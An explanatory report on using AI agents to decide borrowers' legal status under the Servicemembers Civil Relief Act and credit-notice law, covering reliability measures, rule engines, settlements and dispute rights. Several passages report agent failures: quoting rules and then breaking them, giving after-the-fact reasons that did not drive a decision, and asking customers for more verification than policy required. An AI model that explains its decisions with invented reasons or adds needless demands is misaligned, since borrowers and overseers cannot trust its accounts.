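An agent can give different answers when run twice on the same case. Researchers measure this with pass^k, which counts a task only if the agent solves it in all of *k* independent trials (*Learning on the Job*, 2026). *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, outcome consistency. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

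A 90 percent success rate is not enough information about an agent because it can describe different patterns of error. One agent could have a 90 percent chance of getting any case right on any attempt, while another could always get the same 90 cases in a hundred right and the other ten wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Right on all four attempts | 66 percent | 90 percent |
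| Right on all ten attempts | 35 percent | 90 percent |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

In the banking test, the best score was 25.5 percent on a single attempt, but 13.4 percent when a task had to be solved on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second score would have been below 0.5 percent. The agents must therefore have solved some tasks fairly dependably and failed others almost every time.

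Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports accuracy and outcome consistency for agents that handled 26 airline customer-service tasks under a written policy. One agent got 83.1 percent right with a consistency of 0.77. Another got 78.5 percent right, but its consistency was only 0.50. A third had a consistency of 0.69 but got only 32.1 percent right, so its consistency came mostly from repeated failures. Across 15 models and two tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

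The Princeton group removed 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks because of faults, including answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights when the policy prohibited it. A lender that builds its own test should have a lawyer check the answer key before attributing errors to the agent.

Inconsistency leads to unequal treatment as well as errors. With Agent A, two reservists with identical loans and orders can get different answers, and the lender could not explain why one lost her car. Repeated checks increase the chance of an error. If Agent A interpreted the evidence afresh at each of the three checks in CarMax's settlement, it would be right all three times for only 73 percent of borrowers.

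Given these variations, a careless retry rule would cause the lender to miss more protected borrowers. If the lender ran Agent A up to three times on each protected borrower and accepted the first "not protected" answer, it would wrongly clear 27 percent of them, compared with 10 percent if it ran the agent once. It is safer to keep the hold in place after a single "protected" answer and send any disagreement to a person.

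Agent B gives similar cases the same answer, but its ten wrong cases could all be National Guard members. They would lose protection every time, so repeating the check would not reveal the error. To find it, the lender needs to test the agent on cases with known answers from each kind of military service.

A lender's test of the agent should also vary how the borrower writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used questions about government benefits that included every fact needed to answer them, so the right answer didn't depend on the person's style. A lender could describe the same military deployment in formal English, in slang and in a second-language speaker's English, and check that the agent does the same thing each time.

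### Leaving the rule to fixed code

The main alternative is for the model to extract the facts and ordinary code to apply the rule. This idea predates today's agents. *Getting in the Door* (2024) describes an intake tool for tenants seeking legal aid in Missouri that used Python code for location and federal eligibility limits, and kept each legal-aid programme's criteria as plain text.

For a repossession, the lender's lawyers might write the SCRA rule like this. The lender needs a court order if all three statements are true:

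1. On the day of the repossession, the borrower is in military service, or has received orders to report and has not yet done so.
2. She paid a deposit or at least one instalment before her service began.
3. She has not signed a valid waiver.

The code would always require a court order for the reservist who has her orders but has not yet reported. The quality of her writing would not change the result, as long as the model extracted the same dates from her letter.

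The code also needs a third answer, "cannot determine", for cases with missing facts. If nobody knows when the borrower's orders arrived, the code should return that answer and name the missing date so that the agent can ask her for it. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) gave agents a similar task, in which they had to decide whether a user qualified for public benefits while asking as few questions as possible.

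The lender can also prevent the skipped check by programming its system to reject any repossession order that lacks a recent DMDC result for every borrower on the loan. Panavas and colleagues recommend this kind of control outside the model because their agents often quoted a rule correctly and then broke it.

Simpson and colleagues' rule engine got all 225 of their scenarios right, but the engine's own rules were the answer key, so the score is limited evidence of accuracy. They also tested it on 949 outside cases from LegalBench, a published set of legal reasoning tasks, and report that it was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models. The best models now match the engine on much of the original test. Simpson and colleagues argue more convincingly that the engine is more stable, because a vendor can change a model without notice, while the lender's code stays the same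 until someone edits it.

### The CalFresh study

CalFresh is California's food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or stops someone's benefits, it must send a notice explaining why. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested whether software could tell if such an explanation fits the law. "Neuro-symbolic" means that a language model handles the text and formal logic handles the reasoning. They took 50 appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and the system worked in four steps:

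1. OpenAI's o1 model translated the state's CalFresh rules into logical statements, each stored with a citation.
2. The same model translated the county's explanation into statements that used the same terms.
3. Scripts extracted the facts of the case, such as income and household size, from the appeal decision.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, compared the rules, the facts, the explanation and the outcome. If they conflicted, it listed the provisions involved.

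The researchers then reversed the outcome of each case but kept the explanation the same. A notice saying a person's income was too high would now accompany an approval, and the solver should find a contradiction.

In the reported results, the solver classified 97.7 percent of cases correctly. It made no errors in four of the categories and scored 90 percent on student status. It was worse at naming the provision at fault, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where 1 means it named all the right provisions and no others.

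This is good evidence that the method can catch a plain mismatch between a reason and a result. A lender could use it on a note that said, "No court order needed because the borrower sent no written notice," since the bar on repossession applies even if the borrower sends no notice. But the study did not test whether the system could decide eligibility, and a reversed outcome is an easy contradiction to find. Each test case also depended on a single provision, while the reservist's car loan involves several. Because o1 translated both the law and the explanation, it could make the same mistake in both, and the solver would then detect no conflict.

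### Someone has to translate the law

One of the CalFresh cases shows how a solver's answer can depend on how the rules are translated for it. A man in San Diego had a monthly income of $2,678.41 from a part-time job and unemployment benefits, and the county stopped his food assistance. The appeal decision mentions two income limits for a one-person household: $1,354 ordinarily, and $2,082 for people in a special category. The county's calculation used $1,354, while the researchers' worked example used $2,082. His income exceeded both, so the result was the same. If his income had been $1,800, his eligibility would have depended on which limit was used, and the solver would have applied either one without flagging an error.

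Simpson and colleagues guarantee only that their engine will apply the rules as written, not that anyone found all the relevant law or translated it correctly into code. If a lender's code starts protection on the date printed on the orders instead of the day the borrower received them, the engine will make that error for every reservist.

A lawyer should therefore write test cases with the expected answers before a programmer or a model writes the code. The most useful cases test the edges of a rule, such as the day before orders arrive and the day they arrive, orders for 30 days and for 31, and the last day of foreclosure protection and the day after. Both times Congress extended that protection, code that had been correct became wrong. Someone has to watch for such changes, update the code and the expected answers together, and run every test again.

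Some of the law can't be written as code. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that welfare rules contain open-ended standards and discretionary judgments, and lending laws do too. When the question is whether an unusual letter is adequate proof of service, for example, the code should return "needs judgment" and stop. If the lender lets the model fill in the answer so that the code can finish, the result will look like a calculation even though it rests on the model's output.

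## How often are borrowers wrongly treated, and at what cost?

No public figure shows how often lenders get a borrower's legal status wrong, with or without an AI agent. The closest evidence is a study of how often reservists on active duty receive the SCRA's 6 percent interest cap. Most appear not to receive it, probably because they never claim it rather than because lenders decide wrongly. Settlements and one well-documented software fault are better evidence of how wrong decisions arise and what they cost.

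### The study of activated reservists

*Protecting Those Who Protect Us* (Goldman and Katz, 2022), a report for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, tracks the loans of National Guard and Reserve members quarter by quarter to see whether interest rates above 6 percent came down during active duty. It uses a sample of one in every 48 credit records at a national credit bureau, with names removed. The credit bureau matched the sample to the Defense Manpower Data Center's Servicemembers Civil Relief Act data and found 23,736 Guard and Reserve members called to active duty between late 2007 and the end of 2018.

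Interest rates fell on 9.5 percent of eligible auto loans and 5.9 percent of eligible personal loans, counting a loan once for each period of duty it overlapped. Reductions were more common when duty lasted longer, with rates falling on 2.4 percent of auto loans for one quarter of duty and 15.3 percent for five quarters.

Extrapolated to all reservists, the interest reductions they did not receive total about $77.3 million on auto loans and $23.9 million on personal loans. The average loss for each period of duty was $331 per auto loan and $249 per personal loan. These average losses are small partly because borrowers had only six or seven months, on average, to benefit. The loss on a mortgage can be much larger. Goldman and Katz estimate that a borrower who owes $168,000 at 7.5 percent would lose $5,670 over 15 months of duty and the following year.

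Loans with higher rates were less likely to get a reduction, even though their borrowers had the most to gain. Results also varied widely between lenders, which suggests that lenders' procedures matter as well as what borrowers know.

### How far to trust the 9.5 percent

Credit records don't contain interest rates, so Goldman and Katz inferred them from the original loan amount, the term and the required monthly payment. They calculated the payment per $1,000 originally borrowed and looked up the matching rate in a table. They counted a reduction when the inferred rate fell from above 6.5 percent to 6.5 percent or less, using 6.5 rather than 6 percent to allow for imprecision.

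The reservist with the $18,000 car loan at 14 percent would pay about $419 a month, or $23.27 per $1,000 borrowed, assuming a five-year term. If the lender applies the cap in the first month, the payment falls to about $299, or $16.60 per $1,000. In the table, that payment corresponds to a rate near zero, and the study counts it as a reduction.

If her orders arrive later, when she owes only $9,000, the lender must forgive $60 of interest that month. Her payment falls to $359, or $19.94 per $1,000, which corresponds to a rate of about 7.3 percent in the table. The study would record no reduction, even though the lender obeyed the law. The method therefore probably undercounts reductions on older loans.

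It also misses refunds that lenders make after duty ends, when a borrower still has 180 days to claim. Other errors raise the figure, because a variable rate can fall for reasons unrelated to the SCRA. Still, the method detects a real effect, since in a given quarter the inferred rate on an auto loan was eight times as likely to drop below the threshold during duty as outside it (2.72 percent against 0.34 percent).

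In *CFPB Issues SCRA Paper Identifying Underused Benefits*, an article for the law firm Hudson Cook, Dodge (2023) objected that the data were snapshots and the rates were speculative. He also disliked the headline of the CFPB's press release, which said reservists were paying "millions of dollars in extra interest each year"; the release put the figure at $9 million.

Dodge's criticism is fair with regard to the study's precision, but it weakens the main conclusion less. Even if lenders had granted twice as many reductions as the study found, about four in five eligible auto loans would still have gone without one. Dodge also called the study's main recommendations to lenders reasonable.

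The study will be hard to repeat because a 2017 settlement between the Defense Department and Vietnam Veterans of America ended this kind of research access to the DMDC's SCRA site. For the same reason, Goldman and Katz could not follow anyone after 2018, so their figures predate lenders' use of AI agents.

### Unclaimed rights and wrong decisions

A lender that never receives notice doesn't break any rule if it keeps charging 14 percent. The study can't distinguish borrowers who never asked for the cap from those whose requests a lender refused or mishandled, so its 9.5 percent figure doesn't measure the accuracy of lenders or their software.

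Reminders alone don't seem to solve the problem. Goldman and Katz describe a 2020 randomised trial by Castleman, Patterson and Skimmyhorn that emailed and texted servicemembers about the benefit. Few of those who responded completed the steps to receive it. An agent might help more by collecting borrowers' military orders in the same conversation in which they first ask about it.

Repossession is different because the lender must check whether the borrower is on active duty without being asked. Lenders reported repossessing vehicles on 0.32 percent of auto loans per quarter when the borrower was not on active duty, and 0.11 percent when the borrower was. This drop is consistent with lenders obeying the SCRA, but better finances may also have contributed, since borrowers' credit scores rose slightly while they served.

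The remaining 0.11 percent may also include repossessions that weren't violations. Dodge wrote that the study found creditors repossessing servicemembers' cars without court orders, but the study's credit data don't show whether a lender had an order. Some of these borrowers may also have signed waivers or taken out their loans during service.

### What happened when servicers stopped waiting for requests

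Since December 2014, the Education Department has required servicers of federal student loans to check their borrowers against the DMDC site every month and apply the cap without waiting for borrowers to request it. Servicers also had to apply the cap retroactively to periods of duty going back to 2008. A similar requirement followed in 2016 for older, federally guaranteed loans that private lenders held.

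The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of borrowers with the cap rose as a result. Goldman and Katz calculated from GAO's data that more than twice as many borrowers benefited from the retroactive corrections as had previously made written requests. These figures don't show what share of eligible borrowers got the cap. GAO's *Student Loans* (2016) notes that nobody knew how many active-duty servicemembers had student loans, or how many eligible borrowers had missed out.

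The Education Department's earlier reviews of Navient and three other servicers were much more favourable. They found that the servicers had wrongly denied the cap in less than 1 percent of cases between 2009 and 2014, according to eNews Park Forest's *Department Takes Action to Improve Outreach to Borrowers on Active Military Duty*. The department's own inspector general later found its study's design flawed, according to Big Education Ape's *Elizabeth Warren* (2016).

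Even a sound review of denials can miss most of the eligible borrowers who don't get the cap, because many never apply. If 1,000 borrowers qualify, 100 of them apply and the servicer wrongly refuses one, its error rate on applications is 1 percent, but 901 of the 1,000 don't get the cap. A lender that measures its agent only on the requests the agent handles will also leave out the borrowers who never applied.

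A monthly batch search and ordinary code can automatically find most of the eligible accounts without a language model. The legal risk is low for the interest rate cap because, as Dodge points out, section 3937 protects a creditor that relies on wrong DMDC information, as long as the servicemember has not sent written notice and orders. Gaps in the DMDC's data mean the search would still miss some Guard members, who would need a way to send in their orders. An agent that can read documents would be useful for handling those orders.

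### What failed in the enforcement cases

Enforcement cases give details that credit records can't, such as which step of a determination went wrong. The cases below were settled without a trial, so the failures described are the government's allegations, not court findings.

| Company | Alleged failure | Step | People or vehicles | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarMax (2026) | Skipped searches on charged-off accounts, took cars from reservists with future orders, and took some after borrowers said they were serving | Notice, query and rule | At least 28 people | At least $420,000, plus a $79,380 penalty |
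| Vehicle Management Solutions (2026) | Sold or scrapped towed vehicles without checking military status | Query | About 93 vehicles | $220,000, plus a $60,000 penalty |
| Holmes Motors (2026) | Took cars without court orders and failed to refund money on ended leases | Notice, in at least one case, and action | Three repossessions and five leases | $77,348.60, plus a $60,000 penalty |
| Village Capital (2026) | Applied the interest cap wrongly and punished borrowers for asking | Rule and action | At least 41 people | At least $425,000, plus a $79,380 penalty |
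| Sallie Mae and Navient (2014) | Overcharged servicemembers on student loans | Rule and action | Nearly 78,000 people | $60 million |

CarMax's agreement with the Department of Justice requires the company to pay the servicemember $15,000 for each wrongful repossession, plus any equity the borrowers had in the car, with interest. CarMax must also ask the credit bureaus to delete the account from the borrowers' records. The agreement doesn't give the total number of cars CarMax repossessed, so the 28 cases can't be turned into an error rate.

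Vehicle Management Solutions, a towing company in San Antonio, sells people's vehicles to recover what they owe, as lenders do. In the *Settlement Agreement Between the United States of America and Vehicle Management Solutions*, the Justice Department alleges that the company had no SCRA policy or training and took no steps to check owners' military status. The agreement covers sales from August 2020 to June 2025.

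The Justice Department's *San Antonio Tow Company to Pay $280,000 for Illegally Auctioning Servicemember-Owned Vehicles* describes an investigation that began with one complaint, from a servicemember whose car the company had auctioned while he was deployed in Kosovo, and eventually covered about 93 vehicles. A lender that estimates its errors by counting complaints could therefore greatly underestimate them.

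The company now has to look for evidence that a database search would miss, such as uniforms or military paperwork in the car, or statements from the police or the owner. If it knows that an owner has used another surname, it must run a separate DMDC search for each name. A lender could give its agent the same instructions for the lender's own files.

Holmes Motors, a leasing dealership, allegedly took a servicemember's vehicle after she had supplied her military orders. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement Between the United States of America and Holmes Motors, Inc* covers five people who ended their leases and did not get back money they had paid in advance. Each is to receive the refund plus three times that amount. Military orders can therefore create several duties, and an agent that treats them only as a reason to stop a repossession would miss the refund.

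Village Capital, which services home loans guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, allegedly did not apply the 6 percent interest cap back to the date borrowers received their orders, and did not lower their monthly payments by the interest it forgave. According to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, the company also told borrowers that their rates were already below 6 percent when they were higher.

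Ordinary code could prevent most of this by comparing the contract rate with 6 percent before anyone answers the borrower. It would not have prevented the most serious alleged misconduct, which was retaliation against people who asked for the cap. Village Capital allegedly demanded faster repayment of their loans and falsely reported them as delinquent.

The Sallie Mae and Navient case affected far more people. In 2015 the Justice Department announced that nearly 78,000 servicemembers would share the $60 million, or about $770 each on average. In a parallel case, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, faulted the companies for telling servicemembers that they had to be deployed to get SCRA benefits. The law requires active duty, not deployment. A mistake like this in an agent's instructions would also misinform every borrower who asks.

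Some lenders allegedly deny the cap even to borrowers who request it correctly. The Justice Department accused BayPort Credit Union in Virginia of charging more than 6 percent interest to 21 servicemembers who had qualified for the cap and requested it. BayPort agreed to pay nearly $110,000 over the alleged overcharges and repossessions without court orders.

In the four cases from 2026, the companies allegedly did not search the DMDC database, ignored what they knew or misapplied the rule. None of the cases rests on a wrong answer from the database. For an agent, skipped checks and wrong rules are therefore more urgent concerns than the quality of the database.

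But these cases are not a fair sample of errors. The department can sue over a pattern of violations or an issue of public importance, so an isolated mistake rarely becomes a case. The department also uses the DMDC database to look for more victims, so it too may miss a borrower whom the database wrongly shows as not serving.

### A few errors account for most of the money

Since 2011, the Justice Department has obtained over $490 million for more than 153,000 servicemembers under the SCRA, according to the department's Village Capital announcement. The student loan case accounts for about half of those servicemembers but only about 12 percent of the money.

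Foreclosures involved far fewer people but much more money per case. The Justice Department announced that 2,413 servicemembers and their co-borrowers were eligible for over $311 million under settlements with five large mortgage servicers, for foreclosures between 2006 and 2012. That is less than 2 percent of the people and more than 60 percent of the money, or roughly $129,000 per case.

A single error rate counts an overcharge of a few hundred dollars the same as a lost home, so lenders should report an agent's errors separately by the action each error leads to. An agent with a higher error rate could still be safer if its mistakes delay interest refunds but never lead to a foreclosure.

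### The Wells Fargo software fault

In the settlements, people mostly skipped a check or misapplied a rule. At Wells Fargo, software ran a calculation as designed, but the calculation was wrong. The calculation determined whether struggling homeowners qualified for a loan modification, a change in terms that can make payments affordable and prevent foreclosure. The software was also applying eligibility rules to individual borrowers, although qualifying for a modification is not a legal status like military service.

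One input was the cost of the lawyers handling the foreclosure. The software set this cost too high, so some borrowers who should have qualified failed the test. In its quarterly report of August 2018, Wells Fargo disclosed that the error had affected accounts in foreclosure between April 2010 and October 2015. The bank had denied or failed to offer modifications to about 625 customers, and had foreclosed on about 400 of them. It set aside $8 million to compensate affected customers.

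Those figures were too low. In November 2018 the bank disclosed related errors in the lawyers' fees, which had continued until April 2018, and raised its count to about 870 affected customers, 545 of whom had lost their homes to foreclosure. In December 2022 the CFPB put the number of wrongly denied modifications in the thousands and said Wells Fargo had known about the problem for years before fixing it. The CFPB's order totaled $3.7 billion, but that also covered many other kinds of misconduct.

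The case is a warning to lenders that move legal rules from a language model into fixed code. The software treated similar borrowers consistently but made the same error for eight years, so rerunning a borrower's case would have produced the same denial. To find the error, someone had to recalculate the fees independently and compare the results.

Once someone finds a fault, the lender can identify the affected borrowers more easily if fixed code made the decisions than if an agent did. With fixed code, a lender that has kept the inputs can correct the formula, rerun every old case and list the people whose results change. An agent that interprets each file afresh may give a different result on the second run for reasons unrelated to the fault, so the lender would not know which of the original decisions the fault had caused.

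### Why 99.5 percent accuracy can be a poor result

Accuracy figures are hard to interpret because most borrowers are not on active duty. In an invented example, a lender checks 100,000 overdue accounts, of which 1,000 belong to protected borrowers. The check catches 98 percent of the protected borrowers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged as protected | Cleared | Total |
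|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Not protected | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,475 | 98,525 | 100,000 |

The check is right on 99,485 accounts, so a vendor could advertise 99.5 percent accuracy. A program that never finds anyone protected would be only half a point less accurate. The difference is the 980 servicemembers who keep their legal protection because of the check, minus the 495 accounts it wrongly flags.

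Of the 1,475 flags, 495 are false alarms, or about a third. Staff who review the flags may decide the check is unreliable and start dismissing them too quickly. In a sanctions check, each false alarm could be a borrower wrongly matched to a sanctions list, as Sergio Ramirez was.

Only about one in 4,900 cleared accounts was cleared in error, so if the lender reviewed 500 of them at random, it would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one of the 20 missed borrowers. To measure how often the check misses protected borrowers, the lender has to test it on people it already knows to be protected.

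A clean result is also less reliable when there is already a reason to suspect military service. Suppose 1,000 borrowers mention a deployment on the phone and half of them are protected. The same check would miss ten of the 500 protected borrowers and clear about 508 people in all, including those ten. About one clearance in 51 would be wrong, nearly a hundred times the rate among all overdue accounts. An agent that runs a search because of what a caller said should therefore give a clean result less weight than one from a routine batch.

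The lender can also choose a more cautious setting that flags more borrowers. Suppose this setting catches 99.5 percent of protected borrowers but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would miss five protected borrowers instead of 20 and produce 1,980 false alarms instead of 495, or 99 extra false alarms for each additional borrower protected.

If every missed borrower lost a car and the lender paid $15,000 for each, as in CarMax's settlement, the looser setting would save the lender money as long as each false alarm cost less than about $150. That limit should be higher, because the $15,000 leaves out the value of the car and the harm to a servicemember who loses it while on duty. At $129,000 per foreclosure, the lender would break even at about $1,300 per false alarm.

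## What is a borrower told, and how can a decision be contested?

A lender that reviews cleared accounts at random will rarely find the protected borrowers it missed. A borrower knows whether she is serving in the military, so she could often spot the mistake at once if she learned of the lender's determination. US law requires a notice with reasons when a lender refuses credit, but it requires much less when a lender rejects a claim to the 6 percent interest cap or decides that it may repossess a car.

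### When a lender owes a notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B require a notice after adverse action. In the definitions that the CFPB publishes with its official commentary, adverse action means:

- refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer;
- closing an account or changing its terms for the worse, unless the change affects all or nearly all accounts of that class;
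- refusing a requested increase in credit.

The definition excludes action that a lender takes on an account because of default or delinquency, and a refusal to extend credit "because applicable law prohibits" it. If an action fits both the definition and an exclusion, the exclusion governs. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of the regulation, on the eCFR, has the same exclusions.

An agent can trigger the duty to send a denial notice just by what it says in a conversation. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy on their record has denied an application, even if the person was only asking. If a lender refuses a telephone application, it must ask for the caller's name and address so that it can send a written notice. A voice agent's script therefore needs a step that asks for these details.

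The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application, or from taking adverse action on an existing account. It can give its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she may request them within 60 days. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* also contains some exceptions that can keep a wrong determination hidden:

- On a joint application, the lender need notify only one applicant, normally the primary one. If the false match concerned the other, she may hear nothing.
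- A car dealer often sends one application to several lenders. If the buyer accepts credit from one of them, the others don't have to send an ECOA notice, so she may never learn that one refused her over a sanctions alert.
- A lender that needs more information can send a notice of incompleteness instead. It must list what it needs but doesn't have to explain what prompted the request. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has met its notice obligations, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains.

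### The reasons must be the real ones

Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a denial must be specific and must accurately describe the factors it considered. Citing "internal standards or policies" is not enough. If one fact leads to automatic denial, the lender must name that fact. If an application passes credit scoring but fails a separate check, such as sanctions screening, the reason must come from the check it failed, not from its credit score.

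However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Possible sanctions match" could be specific enough, even though it doesn't reveal that the software compared only names.

A language model asked to explain a decision afterwards may give plausible reasons that had nothing to do with it. The lender can reduce this risk by having ordinary code take the reason directly from the check that stopped the application. Guda and colleagues found that, without extra engineering, none of the agent frameworks in their deployment produced evidence good enough to support an adverse action notice. An internal audit found that their system had been using an outdated policy and asking customers for more verification than necessary. A customer refused for not providing the extra documents might have received a notice about missing information, with no indication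 that the request was a mistake.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the reasons requirement to AI. Under the circular, lenders cannot rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when none of the listed reasons is accurate. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

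The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* counted 67 documents in the same group. The CFPB said it wanted to issue less guidance and leave more enforcement to others. The consumer law centre NCLC (2025) noted that the CFPB criticised none of the specific interpretations when it withdrew the guidance.

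Withdrawing the circular did not change lenders' legal duties to applicants. The circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements, and its warning against simply ticking the closest reason on the form came from an appendix to Regulation B.

The 2026 amendments also kept the requirement to give reasons. The April rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, and Guda and colleagues confirm that it did not change the provision on reasons. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a second rule in May removed "denial-reason data" only from what lenders report about small-business loans. An agent that found this phrase in a search could easily misread it as ending the duty to give applicants reasons.

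The reasons requirement should survive however the court challenges to the April rule end, because ECOA itself requires specific reasons.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate notice when someone takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report. The notice must name the credit bureau and explain that the bureau didn't make the decision. It must also tell the consumer that she can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate. This notice doesn't satisfy ECOA, because it gives the source of the information but not the fact that led to the refusal.

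After a dispute, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete whatever it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. It must also forward the dispute to the company that supplied the information, which has its own duty to investigate. The CFPB withdrew several pieces of guidance on that duty in 2025, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, but the duty is set by statute.

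In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court held that these rights apply to sanctions alerts. Sandra Cortez was buying a car in 2005 when the dealer received an alert for a Colombian woman with a similar name who was 27 years younger. When Cortez tried to have it removed, TransUnion's staff told her there was no such alert on her report.

When Sergio Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file in 2011, the company sent a copy that didn't mention the alert, which a borrower needs to see in order to dispute it. It then sent a separate letter about the possible match, but didn't include another summary of his rights.

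If the lender screens the sanctions list itself, there is no bureau report to dispute. The FCRA has a weaker rule for some information from sources other than a bureau. The lender must tell a rejected applicant that she can ask in writing, within 60 days, what kind of information it used. The rule doesn't set a deadline for correcting a mistake or require the lender to reconsider its decision.

### A false sanctions match

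Regulation B requires no notice when a lender refuses a car loan because of a real sanctions match, since the law prohibits the loan. A false match doesn't make the loan illegal, so on a plain reading this exclusion doesn't apply and the applicant is entitled to a notice with the specific reason for the refusal.

But a lender that believes a false match is real may apply the exclusion and send no notice. Wrongly matched applicants, who most need the notice, are therefore the least likely to get it. The same can happen when a lender mistakes an applicant for a covered borrower and refuses a loan that the MLA would prohibit for covered borrowers.

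To avoid this, the lender shouldn't let an agent apply the exclusion for prohibited credit. A person should first confirm that the prohibition applies to this applicant. If the alert came from a bureau, the lender should send the FCRA notice whether or not the exclusion applies, because the FCRA's definition of adverse action also covers decisions on a consumer's application that go against her interests.

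### A refusal to apply the 6 percent cap

Suppose the reservist sends her notice and orders on 1 August. An agent searches the DMDC database, finds no record of active duty and closes the request. This is a mistake of law, because her orders are sufficient under section 3937 even if the database doesn't show her service.

She probably isn't entitled to an ECOA notice. She hasn't applied for credit, and her rate stays at 14 percent, so the lender hasn't changed the terms of her loan. If she had been up to date with her payments and had applied to extend the loan's term, a refusal would have been adverse action. A borrower can therefore be entitled to a fuller explanation when she requests a change the lender is free to refuse than when she claims a legal right.

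The answer may be different if the lender grants the cap and an agent later removes it too soon, because the borrower could argue that this is an unfavourable change to an existing account. The guidance the CFPB withdrew included an opinion on notices to existing borrowers. Lori Sommerfield described that opinion as not very pivotal on a podcast from the law firm Troutman. Regulation B already defines an applicant to include anyone who has received credit.

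Other laws let borrowers dispute errors on some products. A mortgage borrower can send a written notice of error, and the servicer generally has 30 business days to correct the mistake or explain why it found none. Credit card customers can dispute a billing error in writing. Federal law has no similar procedure for an ordinary car loan. The reservist might learn of the refusal only by noticing that her payment is still $419, and to contest it she would have to complain to the lender or a government agency, or sue under the SCRA.

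### A repossession after a missed protection

Repossession after a default falls within the exclusion for delinquent accounts, so it doesn't trigger an ECOA notice. It usually doesn't trigger an FCRA notice either, because the lender relies on its own payment records and a DMDC search rather than a consumer report.

State law generally requires the lender to notify the borrower before it sells the car. The notice covers the sale and how she can get the car back, but not whether the lender checked her military status. If the lender mails the notice to her home while she is on duty elsewhere, she may not see it in time. Even if she does, she may not know that the lender needed a court order.

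If the lender reports the repossession to a credit bureau, she can dispute the entry under the FCRA. Courts disagree about how far bureaus and lenders must investigate disputes that depend on a legal question. Several appeals courts ask whether the alleged error can be objectively and readily verified. Dates of military service should usually pass that test, but a successful dispute would only correct her credit report, and she would not get the car back through it.

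| Wrong determination | ECOA notice | FCRA notice | What the borrower may never learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sanctions match on a loan application | Yes, on a plain reading | Yes, if the alert came from a credit bureau | That the lender compared only her name |
| Refusal to apply the 6 percent cap | Probably not | Usually not | That a database search overrode her orders |
| Repossession of a protected borrower's car | No | Usually not | That the lender ran a search, or failed to |

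### Penalising a borrower for using the SCRA

Section 3919 of title 50 protects a servicemember who applies for or receives a "stay, postponement, or suspension" of an obligation under the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act. The application or relief can't by itself justify refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing loan, or making an adverse report about her creditworthiness. Nor can a lender conclude from it alone that she can't pay. The lender may still act on independent grounds, such as payments she missed before her service.

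An agent could breach this rule without any instruction about servicemembers. Suppose the lender grants the cap and the reservist's payment falls from $419 to $299. An agent that compares her payments with the original contract will find a $120 shortfall every month. It might report her as behind, cut the limit on her credit card, or add "signs of financial stress" to her file, where another agent would read it when she next applies for a loan.

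The wording of section 3919 allows a lender to argue that it doesn't cover an interest cap, because a cap isn't a stay, postponement or suspension. But the Justice Department alleged, among other things, that Village Capital retaliated against borrowers who requested the cap. That case settled, so the court didn't decide whether section 3919 applies. A false report of delinquency could violate the FCRA whether or not it does.

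The section also restricts notes that identify a borrower as a member of the National Guard or Reserve if they are based on her request for relief. The lender still needs her orders to calculate the rate cap and stop a repossession. It can use them and respect the restriction by keeping the orders in a compliance file that its credit and marketing agents cannot read, and giving the loan system only the new rate and the repossession hold.

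Section 3919 protects borrowers who use their SCRA rights, but it doesn't protect military status itself. An agent that gave every applicant with a military address a worse offer might not breach it, because those applicants hadn't asked for relief. ECOA doesn't prohibit discrimination based on military status either. It protects borrowers who exercise their rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, but that act doesn't include the SCRA. Some states, including New York, ban credit discrimination based on military status.

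A lender can test for this, as it can for ITINs, with paired files that differ only in whether the borrower received SCRA relief. The file with relief should show the lower payments as well as the SCRA label, because an agent can infer the relief from the payments.

### European rights to explanation and review

European data protection law regulates automated decisions according to their effect rather than the type of credit action. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can still make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the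 decision.

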